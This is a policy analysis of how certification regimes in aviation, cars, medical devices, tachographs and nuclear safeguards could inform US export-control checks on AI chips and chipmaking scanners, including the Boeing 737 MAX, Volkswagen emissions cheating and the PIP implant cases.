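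Manufacturers must report certain failures, such as fires and flight control faults, within 24 hours of determining that they happened. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive, which tells owners what to inspect, repair or stop doing. Under the eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, an operator who ignores one commits a new violation with every flight.

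### Boeing checks Boeing

The FAA has too few engineers to check every calculation, so for more than 50 years it has authorised some manufacturers' employees to judge compliance on its behalf. In 2018 four US manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In conformity assessment, this is first-party work that a regulator supervises.

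The 737 MAX updated an airliner that the FAA had first certified in 1967. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

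The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, found that the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016. The Boeing employees who represented the FAA often knew more than the agency did:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged the condition "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the FAA's representatives knew of the result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency.
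- In 2013 Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system, because presenting it as new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. One of the representatives agreed to this.
- In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speeds. Hours later, it got the FAA's permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who approved the removal did not know about the redesign.
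- In 2017 and 2018 Boeing knowingly delivered aircraft without a working alert for disagreement between the two sensors, although the alert was part of the approved design. A representative who knew about this did not inform the FAA.

Not all of this broke the rules. For example, Boeing had no duty to share the simulator result. The representatives also had reason to keep quiet. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of those who replied said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

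The committee concluded that excessive delegation had weakened the FAA's oversight. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, however, found that extensive delegation does not compromise safety if the regulator stays involved. In this case, it found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it, and that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had too few experienced engineers.

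The simulator test supports the milder view, because an FAA engineer who worked only from the documents Boeing had to submit would have missed the result too. But each task the FAA delegated gave its own engineers one less chance to ask about MCAS.

The review also criticised how the FAA handled changes. Boeing did not update some certification documents as MCAS evolved. Boeing followed the rules, which let a manufacturer leave unaffected parts of an older design unexamined, but nobody adequately assessed how years of changes worked together. In a covering letter, the review's chairman wrote that complying with every applicable rule "does not necessarily ensure safety".

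The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, following China, the EU and Canada, and kept it grounded for 20 months. It also stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. After a panel came off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA limited production to 38 a month. It had raised the limit to 47 by summer 2026 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

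These measures probably put more pressure on Boeing than fines had. In 2015 the company settled 13 enforcement cases for $12 million and agreed to pay up to $24 million more if it failed to improve. It had made over $80 billion in gross profit in the years when most of the violations occurred.

Boeing has since regained its authority in stages. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). After their findings had been comparable for eight months, Boeing took over issuing all certificates for both models on 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026).

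The alternating weeks resembled the repeat measurements in the Gujarat pollution experiment, but Boeing knew which weeks were its own and that the FAA would compare the results. The trial also covered only the last check on finished aircraft, whereas the MCAS problems arose during design approval.

### Cars that recognised the test

A company that wants to sell a new model of car in the European Union can apply to any member state's authority for type approval. A technical service, often a private testing company, tests sample cars for safety, noise and emissions. Once one authority approves the model, the company can sell it throughout the EU. The authority also checks that the factory can build cars that match the samples, and repeats this check periodically. The manufacturer issues a certificate of conformity for each car, so no outsider has to examine that car before it goes on sale.

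Volkswagen's diesel cars passed these checks while polluting far more on the road than in the laboratory. In the EU emissions test at the time, the car ran on rollers for about 20 minutes, following a fixed pattern of speeds. The US test was also predictable. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) described in a notice of violation how Volkswagen's software recognised a test from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running.

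Volkswagen's software kept the emissions controls fully on during a test but reduced them in normal driving, when the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. The company had installed such software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

Checks on production could not expose this, because each car matched the approved sample, including its software. Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem by fitting portable instruments to three diesel cars and driving them. The two Volkswagens emitted 5 to 35 times the US limit. The results came out in May 2014, and Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. It admitted the deception only when US regulators made clear that they would not certify its next diesel models without an explanation.

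European authorities could have made the same discovery. A European Parliament inquiry concluded in 2017 that no EU or national authority had searched for such software before September 2015. The European Commission's scientists had measured high emissions on the road years earlier, and EU law already banned "defeat devices", which weaken emissions controls in normal use. In December 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that software that improves the controls during approval tests is a defeat device, even if it sometimes does so in ordinary driving too.

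Germany's motor transport authority ordered Volkswagen to recall 2.4 million cars. In 2017 the company agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties, and in May 2025 a German court convicted four of its former managers and engineers of fraud.

The EU reformed type approval in a 2018 regulation that has applied since September 2020. Each member state must now test at least one vehicle on the market for every 40,000 that owners registered there the year before. The Commission can run its own tests, order recalls across the EU and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each vehicle that breaks the rules. EU countries registered about 10.6 million new cars in 2024, which implies roughly:

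10,600,000 / 40,000 = 265 tests a year

This is enough to be useful because all cars of the same version run the same software, so one good road test can expose a fault shared by a million cars.

Approval has also become harder to cheat. New car models have had to pass an emissions test on public roads since September 2017. From 29 November 2026, the Euro 7 regulation of 2024 also requires new models to monitor their own emissions while driving.

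### Implants that did not match their certificate

For all but the simplest medical devices, an EU manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body. A notified body is an independent organisation, usually a private company, that a national government has judged competent to assess devices. The manufacturer chooses and pays it. The notified body examines the design and clinical evidence, more closely for riskier devices, and audits the manufacturer's quality system, but it does not inspect each device.

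The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants under a certificate from the German notified body TÜV Rheinland. The approved design used medical-grade silicone, but PIP filled many of the implants with cheaper industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit beforehand. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that employees hid the evidence before the auditors came.

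French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then about 300,000 women had received PIP implants. A French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison in 2013.

Production checks would have helped here, unlike in the Volkswagen case, because PIP's design was acceptable but its factory did not follow it. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the wrong silicone.

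In February 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that the law at the time did not generally require notified bodies to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to take further steps only if evidence suggested that a device might not comply. Schmitt lost her case in Germany, but in 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent towards other patients. TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it too.

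The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, makes several of the missing checks compulsory. Notified bodies must audit manufacturers at least once a year, visit without warning at least once every five years and test samples of the devices. A lead auditor should normally spend no more than three years in a row on the same manufacturer. Manufacturers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or two days if there is a serious threat to public health. National authorities can take unsafe devices off the market, and a notified body can suspend or withdraw its certificate.

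The stricter rules caused long delays. Notified bodies had to qualify again, and only about 20 had done so when the regulation took effect. By October 2022 they had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates. The EU feared shortages of devices, so in 2023 it extended the May 2024 deadline for products with older certificates to the end of 2027 for the riskiest products and the end of 2028 for the rest.

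In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the system, partly by replacing the five-year limit on certificates with periodic reviews. An EU database of manufacturers, devices and certificates became compulsory in stages from May 2026, years later than planned.

BIS would face a similar problem if it required certified chips before enough laboratories could test them. It would have to either stop exports it was willing to allow or postpone the requirement.

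### What chips and scanners could borrow

BIS could use the same layers of certification for chips and chipmaking tools, but an export licence would need one more layer. The examples in the table are an AI chip that can report its location and a scanner with an exposure counter.

| Layer | AI chip | Scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The owner cannot extract the secret key | The owner cannot reset the counter |
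| Production | The factory gives each chip its own key and keeps no copies | The toolmaker installs and seals every counter correctly |
| Each item | The key belongs to the serial number on the chip | The installed options match the licence |
| Location and use | The chip is in an approved data centre and serves permitted users | The scanner is in its declared fab and prints only mature chips |

A type certificate suits the top row because the feature is the same in every unit. One thorough evaluation can cover half a million chips, and the certificate stays valid until the design changes or someone finds a flaw. Most export conditions concern the bottom row, which a type certificate does not cover, because an owner could drive a certified chip from Singapore to Malaysia without altering its design.

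Aviation regulates the use of aircraft separately from the hardware. An airline needs an operating certificate, its pilots need licences and its mechanics must keep maintenance records. A certificate for the bottom row would be closer to an operating certificate or a licence, since it would depend on the owner's conduct and need regular renewal.

The number of checks must also differ by layer. If BIS applied the EU's rate for cars to a million exported chips, it would test 25 a year. That could be plenty to find a design flaw that all the chips share. But it would probably miss the diversion of 1 percent of the chips, which takes about 300 random checks to detect reliably.

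#### Changes and incidents

The rules on changes in aviation and the E187 cybersecurity scheme would both suit scanners. Replacing a pump would be a minor change, but a package that improves overlay would need approval before the toolmaker installed it. A Chinese fab that fitted a Chinese-made laser would also be altering the certified machine.

The 737 MAX suggests that the certifier should compare an upgraded scanner with its original configuration, since several upgrades may each look harmless. The FAA automatically treats a change as significant if the assumptions behind the original certificate no longer hold, according to the eCFR. Under the same rule, a certifier who had assumed that a scanner's overlay was too poor for multi-patterning would have to start again if an upgrade made it good enough. But rules about changes to the machine would not cover a switch to new masks and recipes.

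Incident reports would be useful for chips because one successful attack may work on every chip of the same model. A designer who learned that someone had extracted a key could be required to tell BIS within 24 hours, and BIS could then order owners to install a fix, much as the FAA issues a directive. In aviation, the 24 hours begin only when the manufacturer determines that a failure has occurred, so a slow investigation can delay the report. For chips, the 24 hours should begin with the first credible evidence.

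#### Withdrawing a certificate

The power to withdraw approval works best against a company that will need another approval. Volkswagen confessed when it risked losing a year's diesel sales in the United States, and Boeing had to satisfy the FAA before it could build more aircraft. Nvidia and ASML are in a similar position because they regularly release new products. If BIS found that Nvidia's location checks did not work, it could refuse to certify the company's next generation of chips.

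BIS has less power over chip buyers than aviation regulators have over airlines. An airline has to stop flying a grounded aircraft because airports, insurers and air traffic controllers will not let it fly. A data centre can keep using a chip after BIS withdraws its certificate, unless the chip needs a licence renewal to run. If it does, withdrawal could also disable the chips of honest owners who had nothing to do with the flaw, much as the grounding of the 737 MAX kept airlines from using their aircraft. BIS might therefore hesitate to withdraw the certificate of a widely used chip.

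### Owners, markets and borders

Airlines and patients share the regulator's interest in safety because a crash or a ruptured implant harms them directly. They report faults and usually welcome repairs. Diesel cars are a closer comparison for export controls, since the exhaust mostly harms other people and a driver may never notice it. But few Volkswagen owners knew about the software used to cheat emissions tests, and hardly any had sought out a car that broke the rules. A smuggler buys a chip to break the rules, and would try to exploit a reported fault in its location check.

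Car regulators can also buy or borrow an ordinary car and test it without telling the manufacturer. The West Virginia researchers needed no permission from Volkswagen. Outsiders can likewise buy AI chips and look for weaknesses in their design, which is a good reason to publish what a certificate covers. But buying an immersion scanner would not show them how a particular fab has been using its own. Surgeons' reports helped to expose PIP, but a fab's customers may be the buyers the controls are meant to exclude, so regulators can't rely on them to report violations.

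The FAA and the European authorities have legal power over the companies that sell and use certified products in their territory. They can enter a factory, order a recall and prosecute managers. Countries often accept one another's findings for aircraft that cross borders. For example, the FAA can issue a type certificate for a foreign aircraft after the authority in the country of design certifies that it meets the requirements.

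That arrangement depends on both countries wanting safe aircraft. China grounded the 737 MAX before the United States did, and its aviation authority joined the review of how the FAA had certified the aircraft. The US government could not expect the same help with a scanner in Shanghai, because it would be asking China to enforce a limit on its own chip industry.

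## How do certification schemes cope with owners who want to cheat?

Trucking companies, countries under nuclear inspection and owners of nuclear warheads may gain by defeating the devices that check on them, which makes them more like chip smugglers than airlines. The designers of those devices expected attempts to defeat them.

### The recorder in the truck

Truck drivers in the European Union may normally drive up to nine hours a day and must take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours. A company that ignores these limits can deliver more goods with the same trucks. Most heavy trucks therefore carry a tachograph, which records when the truck moves and who is driving.

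*Regulation (EU) No 165/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) introduced the "smart" tachograph. A motion sensor, usually on the gearbox, sends signals to a recorder in the cab. The driver inserts a personal smart card, and the recorder saves the truck's position at the start and end of the working day and after every three hours of driving.

The manufacturer of a new model needs three certificates before a member state can approve it:

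- A recognised certification body confirms that the equipment is secure, using Common Criteria, the method that evaluators could also apply to AI chips.
- The national approval authority confirms that it works properly, for example that it withstands electrical interference.
- A single laboratory under the European Commission confirms that it works with other manufacturers' recorders and cards. This certificate lapses after six months if the model has not gained approval, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Tachograph Cards Status*.

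After approval, manufacturers must test for new weaknesses at least every two years. The certification body also checks that nobody could exploit known flaws using publicly available knowledge. If a flaw is serious enough, the member state can withdraw its approval. A standard based on public knowledge may suit trucks, but it is too low for exported AI chips, whose owners may have government laboratories and unpublished knowledge.

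Even a secure tachograph recorder produces false records if it receives false signals. An approved workshop therefore pairs the sensor and recorder with secret keys, so that the recorder can reject an unfamiliar sensor, and seals the vulnerable connections. Under EU rules published on EUR-Lex, an approved workshop or fitter must replace a broken seal within seven days, and an officer who removes a seal during a check must record its number, the vehicle and the time. Workshops examine every tachograph at least every two years.

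A usage counter on a scanner would need similar protection. An engineer would pair it with the sensor that detects exposures, seal the connection between them and record every repair that broke the seal. Engineers could check the seals at each six-monthly service, four times as often as workshops must check the seals on a truck.

### How many trucks cheat?

Estimates of tachograph tampering vary widely. In October 2020, officers across Europe checked 206,304 trucks and found 321 manipulated tachographs, or 0.16 percent, according to ROADPOL's *Manipulating Tachographs On the Rise*. *Fraude met tachografen staat handhaving rij- en rusttijden in de weg*, published by the Dutch transport inspectorate (ILT) in December 2018, cites checks that found manipulation in 5 to 30 percent of trucks, though the 30 percent comes from a sample of only 33. In ILT's own targeted inspections, the rate was one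 in six. trans.info's *Dutch transport inspectorate* attributes an estimate of 30 to 50 percent to ILT but doesn't explain how ILT arrived at it.

The true rate probably lies between the extremes. Targeting suspicious trucks raises the measured rate, while quick roadside checks can miss well-hidden tampering. ILT reported that officers could easily find older kinds of fraud but could hardly detect newer ones without a long examination. It suspected that better-hidden fraud might explain a fall in recorded driving-time violations. A scanner counter could mislead in the same way, since a year of perfect readings might mean either that the fab had complied or that it had defeated the counter.

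Some workshops helped owners cheat. In 2017 and 2018 ILT investigated five altered tachographs that a truck owner had bought from an Eastern European company and an officially approved fitter had installed. The fitter was required to test the devices and report any manipulation, but did not. ILT found it hard to act against suppliers and fitters because Dutch law set no penalty for possessing an altered tachograph. It concluded that it could no longer guarantee good enforcement of the rules on driving hours.

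The penalties for trucking companies were also low. Tampering usually costs about €3,000 and earns a company much more, an ILT inspector said in trans.info's *Authorities in Netherlands calculate annual losses caused by tachograph manipulation*. The maximum fine was €4,400 until the government decided to raise it to over €10,000, according to the Dutch infrastructure minister's 2019 letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat*. Even at the higher maximum, a company caught once in ten years would pay only about €1,000 a year on average.

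The government also made it possible to suspend or withdraw the card a fitter needs to work. It ended approvals for mobile workshops from 2025 because these workshops were prone to fraud. A certifier of scanners would likewise need power over individual engineers as well as the companies that employ them.

The EU relied more on technology. Officers can now read data from a smart tachograph by radio as the truck drives past. The data include the latest attempted security breach, the longest power cut and the recorded speed. In ILT's *Pilots DSRC smart tacho* (2021), an inspector gives the example of a truck that is visibly moving while its recorded speed is zero, which is suspicious. The data cannot lead to an automatic fine, so an officer has to stop the truck and examine it.

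Inspectors could also compare a scanner's or chip's records with what they observe. They should investigate a counter that does not increase while wafers move through the scanner, or an AI chip recorded as idle while its server draws full power.

The satellite receiver measures the truck's movement independently of the gearbox sensor. Since 24 December 2025, new vehicles have needed a version that can check whether the signals it uses to calculate positions really come from Europe's Galileo satellites, according to Eurowag's *Tachograph Forum organized by European Commission, DG MOVE* (2026).

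New equipment takes years to replace the old. New trucks have needed smart tachographs since June 2019, but only about 2 percent of the vehicles that officers stopped in 2021 and 2022 had one, according to the European Commission's *Social rules in road transport* (2024). The number of officers trained to analyse digital tachographs fell from 20,058 in 2019 and 2020 to 17,081 in 2021 and 2022. Over the same time, manipulation and misuse rose from 4 to 6 percent of roadside offences, which could reflect more fraud or better detection. Tampering continues, and in November 2026 Spanish police arrested two drivers over a manipulated tachograph, according to The Leader's *Two drivers arrested over tampered tachograph on AP-7 near Cartagena* (2026).

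### Seals and cameras at nuclear plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons. These checks are called safeguards. Each country declares its material, and inspectors compare its accounts with their own measurements:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Inspectors investigate any result that measurement errors cannot explain. The IAEA decides how often to check by estimating how quickly a country could use the material in a bomb. For separated plutonium, the interval is about a month. A certifier of scanners could set its schedule in a similar way. As calculated earlier, a scanner could print the critical layers for about 3,700 wafers of 7-nanometre chips a month. To detect diversion before the fab had made 10,000 such wafers, the certifier would have to check at least every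 2.7 months.

Between measurements, seals and cameras help to show that nothing has changed. The traditional seal is a single-use copper and brass cap, which reveals entry but cannot prevent it. Inspectors have relied on it since the 1960s, according to the IAEA. The agency photographs the unique pattern of scratches inside each cap before use and compares it when the seal comes back, so a cheat would have to reproduce the scratches as well as the cap.

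The IAEA uses cameras to record long operations, such as refuelling a reactor. Its *Equipment Used in Safeguards* describes camera housings that detect and record tampering. The agency encrypts and authenticates the pictures, so an operator cannot simply substitute old footage. Inspectors also scan rooms with lasers and compare the scans with earlier ones. A scan of a fab could reveal a missing machine or a new opening for an overhead track without recording any process recipes.

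Critics writing for the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, objected that the IAEA's metal seal was originally a US domestic device, meant to protect owners from thieves. A safeguards seal has to work even when the owner is the suspect. Staff at US national laboratories replied that they had modified the seal for this purpose, but the critics found only minor changes. The E187 cybersecurity certificate for chipmaking tools has the same weakness, because it is designed to protect a tool's owner and not to catch an owner who cheats.

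Sometimes the IAEA shares an instrument with the plant operator instead of installing a second one. The IAEA then has to approve and install every upgrade and software patch, and the operator may never see some of the data. Without proper protection, the agency could not know whether anyone had tampered with its data.

A certifier could share a scanner's exposure sensor with the fab, which needs the same signals to run its line. The sensor would have to sign the data before the fab's computers received it. Fabs would probably refuse to wait for a certifier to approve every patch to the scanner's control software, so the toolmaker should keep the counting software separate.

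The IAEA also needs the country's agreement to install its equipment. Under the safeguards agreement described in *Containment and Surveillance* (2021), the agency may fit seals and cameras only where the detailed arrangements provide for them. BIS could write similar rights into licences for new scanners, but for machines already in Chinese fabs its main leverage would be control over servicing.

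### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre and found the declared nuclear material in order. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the agency much wider powers, and its inspectors uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors had not been entitled to enter on routine visits. Iraq had also built a much larger plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad.

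The accounts for the declared material balanced because the secret programme relied on material and plants that Iraq had not declared. The agency could in principle demand a "special inspection" elsewhere, but it had never used this power to look for hidden sites. Over the next few years, it made several changes:

- In 1992 its governing board confirmed that special inspections could cover undeclared sites. It also asked countries to submit the design of a nuclear plant as soon as they decided to build it.
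- From the mid-1990s inspectors took dust samples from surfaces, because laboratories can detect enriched uranium in microscopic particles.
- In 1997 the agency adopted the Additional Protocol, an agreement that countries can choose to join. They must declare much more, including the manufacture and export of certain nuclear equipment. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site, in some cases at two hours' notice.

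More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but it still depends on their cooperation. Iran stopped applying it in 2021. When North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, the agency could only report the matter to the Security Council.

Checks on declared scanners would have the same blind spot, since even perfect counters on them would miss wafers that the fab exposed on an unregistered machine next door. An inspector at SMIC would want the right to enter every building on the site at short notice, including those across the reported wafer bridge. The certifier could start with a list of scanners from the toolmakers' sales records. That would be easier than tracing uranium, since only ASML and Nikon make the best immersion scanners, but the records would not cover machines that China builds for itself.

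AI chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's figures for the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip does not necessarily reveal which building it is in, and the large data centres that Epoch AI had located held only 15 percent of all the chips.

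Satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect that if dangerous AI comes to need fewer chips, inspectors will become unable to find hidden sites while they can still monitor declared ones.

### Checking a warhead without seeing inside

A country that agrees to dismantle nuclear warheads may have to prove that a sealed container really holds one. Its experts, called the host, will not let foreign inspectors look inside. A radiation detector could confirm that the container holds plutonium, but the full measurement might reveal secrets of the design. Specialists therefore place an information barrier between the detector and the inspector:

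1. Both sides agree on a test, such as whether the plutonium has the mix of isotopes typical of weapons. (Isotopes are versions of an element with different atomic weights.)
2. The detector measures the radiation, and a processor inside a shielded box compares the result with the agreed limits.
3. A green light shows that the object has passed, and a red light that it has failed. Nobody sees the measurement itself.

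Britain and Norway jointly built an information barrier in a project that began in 2007. The United States, Russia and the IAEA had worked on similar equipment from 1996 to 2002. No treaty has yet used one on a warhead, so the evidence comes from laboratories and exercises.

The host has to confirm that the device is safe near explosives and does not leak secrets, for instance through radio signals. Specialists call this host certification, though the host is not an independent third party. The inspector has to authenticate the device, which means confirming that the green light depends on the plutonium and not on a hidden switch.

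For a scanner, the fab's owner would be the host. The certifier wants an accurate count, but the owner wants to keep the line's output secret. An information barrier could use the exposure and wafer counts to calculate the average number of passes per wafer, and show only whether it was below an agreed limit, such as 6.3 for a 28-nanometre line.

The two sides would have to fix the limit in advance. If the certifier could change it freely, each answer would halve the range of possible averages. Ten answers would narrow an average between 0 and 10 to a range of:

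10 / 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.01 passes per wafer

The guarantee processor in the flexHEG design would give AI chips a similar barrier. The owner would want to confirm that the processor's reports leaked nothing secret, such as part of an AI model. The inspector would want to know that the reports came from the real chip and covered all the chip's work.

### Who touched it last?

Both sides can examine an information barrier and still disagree about whether to trust it. The host will want to inspect it privately before it goes near a warhead, and could alter it then. The host may also refuse to let the inspector take the device apart afterwards, in case it has stored something secret. If the inspector instead has the device last before it is used, the host has to worry about hidden recorders.

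One safeguard is to build several identical units and choose among them at random. Suppose the two sides build ten. After the host examines them privately, the inspector picks one for the measurement and five others to take home and dismantle. The host has little reason to keep those five, because they have never been near a warhead. If the host has altered one unit, the inspector has a one-in-ten chance of using it for the measurement and a one-in-two chance of dismantling it. If the host has altered two, the chance of dismantling at least one rises to 78 percent.

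Another answer is to use a processor simple enough to examine completely. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019), by Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser, describes a prototype built around the 6502, a 1975 processor also used in the Apple II. The 6502 has only about 3,500 transistors, compared with 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. Its makers could hardly have planned to cheat in a warhead inspection decades later, and either side can buy old copies for comparison.

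The two sides can also keep the device in joint custody between examination and use. Each applies its own seal, and neither can enter the storage room alone.

| Answer | Exposure counter on a scanner | AI chip that signs reports |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | The certifier picks which counters to install and which to dismantle | Inspectors dismantle a sample, and buyers cannot choose particular chips |
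| Simple processor | Suitable, because counting needs little computing | Suitable for a small security module but not for the AI processor |
| Joint custody | Possible until installation, and with both sides' seals afterwards | Possible in the factory, but impractical once the owner has the chip |

The counter is the better fit because the certifier can replace it separately. At each visit, the certifier could install another counter at random and take the old one away to examine. The fab might accept this if the counter stored only a running total. But the exposure sensor would stay inside the scanner, where the fab could alter it between visits, so the certifier would still need independent evidence, such as wafer samples.

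For AI chips, Aarne and Petrie suggest giving each buyer a random selection of the finished devices. Otherwise, if someone in the factory secretly altered 1,000 chips out of a million, a buyer who knew about the plot might order exactly that batch. With random selection, an order of 10,000 chips would contain only about ten altered ones, far too few for a large secret training run.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest that rival groups of countries make the sealed enclosures for each other's chips. Each side would then want to build an enclosure that the other could not open. Aarne and Petrie advise against doing the same with guarantee processors, because a hidden flaw could let one side restrict the other's chips.

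In the fab that makes the guarantee processors, some of the manufacturing equipment would be locked to a single approved design, and an international official would have to authorise any change. This lock would be easier to define than a limit on a scanner in an ordinary fab, because an ordinary fab may make thousands of different mature chips.

All these measures protect an AI chip only until delivery. After that, everything depends on the chip's own tamper protection.

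### Missing traces and millions of chips

When a safeguard fails, such as a seal breaking, nuclear inspectors can often recover by measuring the material again, because plutonium and uranium stay radioactive for thousands of years. An AI chip leaves no comparable trace of its past work. After training a banned model, it looks the same as before, and the heat it gave off is soon gone. The model may survive, but its owner can copy it elsewhere and delete the original.

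The wafers that carry a machine's exposure patterns leave the fab within months, so a counter or chip has to record the activity as it happens. Nobody can fill a gap in the record later by measuring the machine. The certifier should decide in advance how to respond to a gap. For example, it could require a fab whose counter failed for a week to hand over extra wafers for testing.

AI chips are also far more numerous than the items nuclear inspectors check. The IAEA's core group of about 275 inspectors verified some 27,900 seals in 2021, or about 100 each. At that rate, checking all 20.2 million frontier AI chips once a year would take around 200,000 inspectors. Sealing the chips in racks of 72 would leave about 280,000 racks to check, which would still take 2,800 inspectors, ten times the IAEA's core group. Even 500 scanners, with four seals each, would need only about 20 inspectors, plus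 the engineers to work out what the scanners had been making.

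## Does certification strengthen the controls on tools or weaken them?

Most analysts of export controls agree that a Chinese fab can buy a machine for making mature chips and then use it to make advanced ones. Some would refuse the sale, while others would allow certain sales and check what the buyer does afterwards.

### The case for refusing sales

Patel and colleagues want governments to treat all Chinese fabs as interchangeable. They argue that companies can set up new fabs faster than BIS can add them to the Entity List. They estimate that a network of fabs linked to Huawei spent $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022. More than half of the equipment came from US companies.

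The American Enterprise Institute would base the controls on what a machine can do. Officials can check a scanner's overlay, aperture and wavelength before it leaves the Netherlands, but they may never get inside the factory to see how it is used. Under this approach, BIS would no longer have to show that a buyer intended to misuse the machine. A presumption of denial for the whole of China would also make it pointless to set up a new company to avoid the Entity List.

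EUV scanners are the best evidence for this approach. The Dutch government has blocked their export to China since 2019, and nobody has had to inspect a Chinese fab to enforce the ban. The American Enterprise Institute credits it with holding China to 1 or 2 percent of the capacity of the US-led chip industry.

Refusals still need some enforcement. In 2024 Patel and colleagues reported that Lam Research could legally sell a Chinese fab an etching chamber it could not ship from the United States, as long as the chamber came from its Malaysian factory and no US persons took part. The American Enterprise Institute accepts that a buyer might import a scanner in pieces, although assembling one would be much harder than buying it whole. Patel and colleagues also want BIS to repeat its end-use checks regularly instead of only at installation.

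Under a complete ban, toolmakers would also lose the operating data that advanced machines send to their support staff, because they would have to withdraw that support. Patel and colleagues were unsure how valuable this data is, because Chinese security laws restrict what companies can pass on to foreigners.

### The case for checked access

Burga, who proposed the High Security certificate for AI chips, objects to blanket bans because they have to cover every country that smugglers might use. US restrictions on AI chips spread from China and a few other countries in 2022 to all but 18 countries in January 2025. Broad restrictions cost US companies sales to honest buyers and create openings for foreign competitors. Burga would tighten the rules only for chips that lack security features.

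BIS set a precedent for this in 2016, when it exempted sensitive data from its usual export restrictions if the owner encrypted it to a set standard. US arms-export rules later adopted a similar exemption. Burga notes that all the major US cloud companies now sell storage that meets the standard. This is good evidence that an exemption can change what companies build, but weaker evidence about buyers, because people with sensitive data usually want encryption, while a smuggler does not want a chip that reports its location.

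Supporters of private audits add that checks would cost very little compared with the goods. Licensing also produces information that a refusal does not, because a buyer who hopes for a licence has a reason to disclose its owners, sites and customers. Similarly, the Congressional Research Service says that where AI chips are sold to countries that need no licence, BIS arguably lacks a clear view of global sales.

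A government could adopt both proposals, because Burga opposes using certified features to justify chip sales to China, while the American Enterprise Institute's plan concerns chipmaking tools for China. The proposals conflict over goods that go to China legally: tools for foreign-owned fabs, tools for Chinese fabs that promise to make mature chips, and AI chips such as the H200.

### Dutch and ASML objections

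The Dutch government objects to the US Congress deciding where ASML can sell its machines. Stan (2026) reported in *Dutch minister heads to Washington as MATCH Act joins US defence bill* that trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma travelled to Washington on 9 December to lobby against the act. In November he had told the Dutch parliament that the MATCH Act goes "way too far". An ASML executive told parliament that the curbs could erode the company's technological lead and provoke Chinese retaliation.

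China bought 70 percent of the immersion scanners ASML sold in 2024 and provided more than a third of its revenue, according to the American Enterprise Institute. The research firm Morningstar has estimated that the act puts €5 billion to €7 billion of ASML's sales there at risk, but expects ASML to be able to sell most of those machines elsewhere. Stan noted that ASML cannot meet demand in 2027 or 2028. Lost revenue therefore seems a weak objection for the next two years, though demand may not stay so high.

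Retaliation is a more serious concern. Even supporters of a ban expect it, and it has worked before. The Congressional Research Service reports that the United States suspended its rule on companies majority-owned by Entity List firms in return for China suspending its own new export controls. Those controls would have made foreign manufacturers disclose how they use Chinese materials and parts.

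Export controls may speed up substitution, because a Chinese fab that cannot buy from ASML has to use Chinese machines, which gives their makers money and experience. But China was trying to replace foreign suppliers years before the current controls. In 2014 its government set the goal of a world-leading chip industry at every stage of production. Patel and colleagues argue that selling China foreign machines speeds up substitution too. Chinese fabs often install a domestic machine beside an imported one, run the same experiments on both and use the results to improve the domestic machine. Both effects are plausible, and nobody has measured which is larger.

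Certification could also encourage buyers to switch to Chinese suppliers. Tang and Tran (2026) argue in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that each extra layer of monitoring can shorten the time that Chinese companies depend on US chips. A fab owner who dislikes foreign inspectors likewise has a reason to buy Chinese tools.

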